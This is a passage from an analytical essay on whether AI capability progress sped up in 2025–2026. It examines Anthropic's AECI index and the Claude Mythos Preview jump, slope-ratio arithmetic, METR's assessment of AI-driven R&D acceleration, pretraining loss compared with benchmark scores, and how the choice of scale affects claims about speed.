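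The mathematics case also passes the last step. Seventeen months after the Olympiad, models were solving much harder problems than the Olympiad's, so the 2025 gain lasted. The poor USAMO results that Petrov and colleagues published also reflected a real weakness at the time, which developers then largely fixed.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic made a broader claim, reporting that Claude Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6. This claim was harder to check because only selected partners could use the model.

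Anthropic measured the jump with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the model's system card, explains that AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores link the two sets of benchmarks, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with public ones. Anthropic also trained the model, built most of the tests and ran them. If its training happened to favour the kind of task its staff like to write, scores on hundreds of the benchmarks could rise together.

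In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line.

Anthropic also expressed the jump as a slope ratio, which is the rate of progress after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Both ratios describe the same jump, and a simple formula shows why they differ so much. Suppose a model is *d* points above a trend with slope *s*, and came out *t* years after the break. A new line from the trend at the break to that model then has:

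slope ratio = 1 + *d*/(*s* × *t*)

Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 came out 61 days before it. With *d* = 5.8 and *s* = 13.6, the formula gives a ratio of 2.2 for a break at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 for a break at Opus 4.6. Anthropic's ratios are further apart, probably because its lines also had to fit other models. A break one week before the release would give a ratio of 23. A slope ratio that depends on one new model is a poor guide to future progress, because it treats a single step as a permanent change of speed.

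If Anthropic's pace had risen to 28.8 points a year, its best models would be about 13 points above the old trend a year after the break. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, they would stay about 6 points above it. In April 2026, nobody could tell which would happen.

The gain mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, because the gains came from "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D". It attributed them to specific advances its researchers had made without much help from the models of the time. The timing makes this plausible, since an early version of Mythos Preview became generally available to staff only on 24 February. But Anthropic didn't publish what the advances were, so outsiders couldn't check, and it was less confident that the model was below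 the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. Whether AI caused the gain is also a separate question from whether the gain was real, since human researchers can produce durable gains too.

METR's test was the obvious source of evidence from outside Anthropic. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, up from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the trend would have predicted about 18 hours. METR had too few long tasks to measure much beyond 16 hours, so its result fits both a jump and no jump. The result does confirm, on tasks that Anthropic didn't write, that the model was at least close to the trend's prediction.

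The security results were more informative. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so the training data is very unlikely to describe it. The makers can also check a reported flaw themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's grading.

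These results resemble a proof of an open problem, but the comparison with earlier models is less clear. The number of flaws a model finds depends on how much code it searches and how much computing it uses, so a fair test would give Opus 4.6 the same code and the same amount of computing. Anthropic also chose which findings to describe. Withholding the model from general sale cost Anthropic revenue, which is some further evidence that it believed the results, though the decision also brought publicity. The evidence supports a real gain in security work and related programming, but gives less support to the exact figure of 5.8 points, which covers many other subjects.

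### Had the pace of progress changed?

Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added evidence on whether Mythos Preview had been a single step. It concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates, which compare the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

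| Basis for the estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is a measurement error and the true figure is probably nearer 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and the true figure is probably nearer 1.9.

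The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest that Mythos Preview was a single step and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks this view becomes untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are added. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. This seems the most natural reading, because Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus. A larger model can produce a one-off step, and faster research can then make later progress steeper. This reading is also consistent with Opus 4.7 landing close to the old trend.

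The earlier period begins at almost the same time as the speedup of about 90% that Epoch AI found on the public index, so it wasn't slow. If both estimates are right, and a point means the same on both indices, Anthropic's recent pace is about 3.6 times the industry's pace before April 2024 (1.9 × 1.9). Epoch AI later found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it mainly to reasoning models. The choice of models can create an apparent break, so Epoch AI prepared the data in several ways, such as including only models that had set a record or only the main numbered releases of three companies.

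The public index gives a rough check on the more recent change. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5, released ten months earlier, has a fixed score of 150. The index therefore rose about 15 points a year between them, or between 11 and 19 across that range. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the rate was about 18. So the public index showed no sign of a doubling by June 2026. This comparison covers only three models and leaves out unreleased models and everything after that month, but it is a reason to give some weight to METR's lower figure of 1.4 when the claim is about the whole industry.

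METR's assessment is only partly independent of Anthropic. METR did its own analysis, so it could catch mistakes or wishful thinking in Anthropic's, but it used Anthropic's benchmark scores, and an error in those would affect both analyses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun everything with its own harness. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that the link between progress on well-specified tasks and wider ability is uncertain.

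The evidence that could settle some of this isn't public. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers, is believable, but readers have to rely on METR's account because they can't check the data themselves.

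Several facts make METR's word more credible, though they can't replace a second measurement. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disagreed with Anthropic on a related point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

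METR's view of the cause is even harder to check. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tests whether this is plausible. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation uses a formula like Redwood Research's but works backwards from the overall gain. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If staff and experiments matter equally to those improvements, staff would have to work four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times.

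Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, and Cotra observes that the two figures match surprisingly well. The match is weak corroboration, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up and because the required figure depends heavily on the assumed importance of experiments. A threefold improvement in algorithms would need staff to be nine times as fast if staff and experiments contributed equally, but only about 4.8 times as fast if staff contributed 70% and experiments 30%.

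### Two measures that disagree for a known reason

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how well it does so on text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for every token, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so a lower loss means better prediction. This measure is a useful complement to benchmarks because it needs no exam questions, answer key or grader.

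Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with his own company's figures. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares loss with AECI. The table combines that comparison, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports it, with scores Epoch AI published on the public index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
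| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (also known as 3.6) | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o on AECI, although their losses are almost identical. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. This mismatch doesn't show that o3's benchmark scores are artifacts because, as Kaplan explains, loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's gain came from that stage, so it would not appear in the loss.

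GPT-4.5 provides a test of this explanation, which could otherwise look like an excuse invented after the measures disagreed. OpenAI improved it over GPT-4o mainly with a larger pretraining run, and didn't make it a reasoning model. If loss and AECI both work as Kaplan describes, both should improve. Loss falls by 0.028 and AECI rises by 10 points, as expected. Using both measures therefore helps show where a gain came from, which neither can do alone.

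The last two columns are also a small check on AECI. If Anthropic's own benchmarks inflated its models' scores, the three Claude models should score higher on AECI than on the public index. Two score slightly lower, and the third is a fixed reference point on the public scale. The match for OpenAI's models is less informative because the two indices share much of their data. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, so this check doesn't test whether AECI is biased for or against Mythos Preview and its successors.

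Loss is also some evidence that progress has sped up outside Anthropic. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A flaw in Anthropic's benchmarks can't have caused this change. But the ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which reasoning models transformed what AI could do.

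The loss figures could contain artifacts too. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph reflects one, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. The text comes from the company's own code, so a newer model trained on more such code might predict it better without improving as much elsewhere. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because each measures loss in its own way. If regulators made loss a target, developers could manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would greatly understate its ability.

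### Are all index points worth the same?

A claim that progress is "twice as fast" assumes that a point on an index represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. This assumption is questionable because the spacing of the points comes from the logistic curve that converts scores into capability, and statisticians chose that curve largely by convention.

On the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 50% to 73%. Another common S-shaped curve, 1 − exp(−*e*ˣ), makes the first step 0.79 units and the second 0.64, and its mirror image reverses these values. Successive models that score 27%, 50% and 73% at regular intervals therefore make steady progress on the logistic scale, slow down by about a fifth on the second scale and speed up by about a quarter on the third. Scores on many overlapping benchmarks help to choose between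 the curves, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which is doubtful. New benchmarks can also distort the trend, because their makers design them to separate the models available at the time.

Time horizons have the same problem, because neither hours nor doublings are obviously the right unit for capability. The step from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) added more hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was about one and a quarter doublings.

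The objection could undermine claims about the size and speed of gains, such as "five months ahead of the trend" or "1.9 times the earlier pace". But Mythos Preview would still score higher than Opus 4.6 however the scale were stretched.

Even some claims about speed survive. Suppose true capability is a smooth, increasing function *f* of the index value *C*. By the chain rule:

rate of progress in capability = *f*′(*C*) × rate of progress in *C*

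If the pace changes suddenly, *C* is the same just before and just after the change, so *f*′(*C*) is the same too and cancels out of the ratio. A sudden change from 15 to 29 points a year is therefore close to a doubling at that moment on every smooth scale. If the change is gradual, the models at the end of the period are on a different part of the scale from those at the start, so stretching the scale can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, which shows a constant pace. With so few models on either side of October 2025, it is hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

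Measuring the size of a gain in units that already mean something avoids the problem. METR's pilot on a fixed research task measured the newer model's advantage in hours of work. An hour of a researcher's time is worth about the same with either model, so calculating the speedup requires no assumption about the shape of a curve, although the result applies to only one task.
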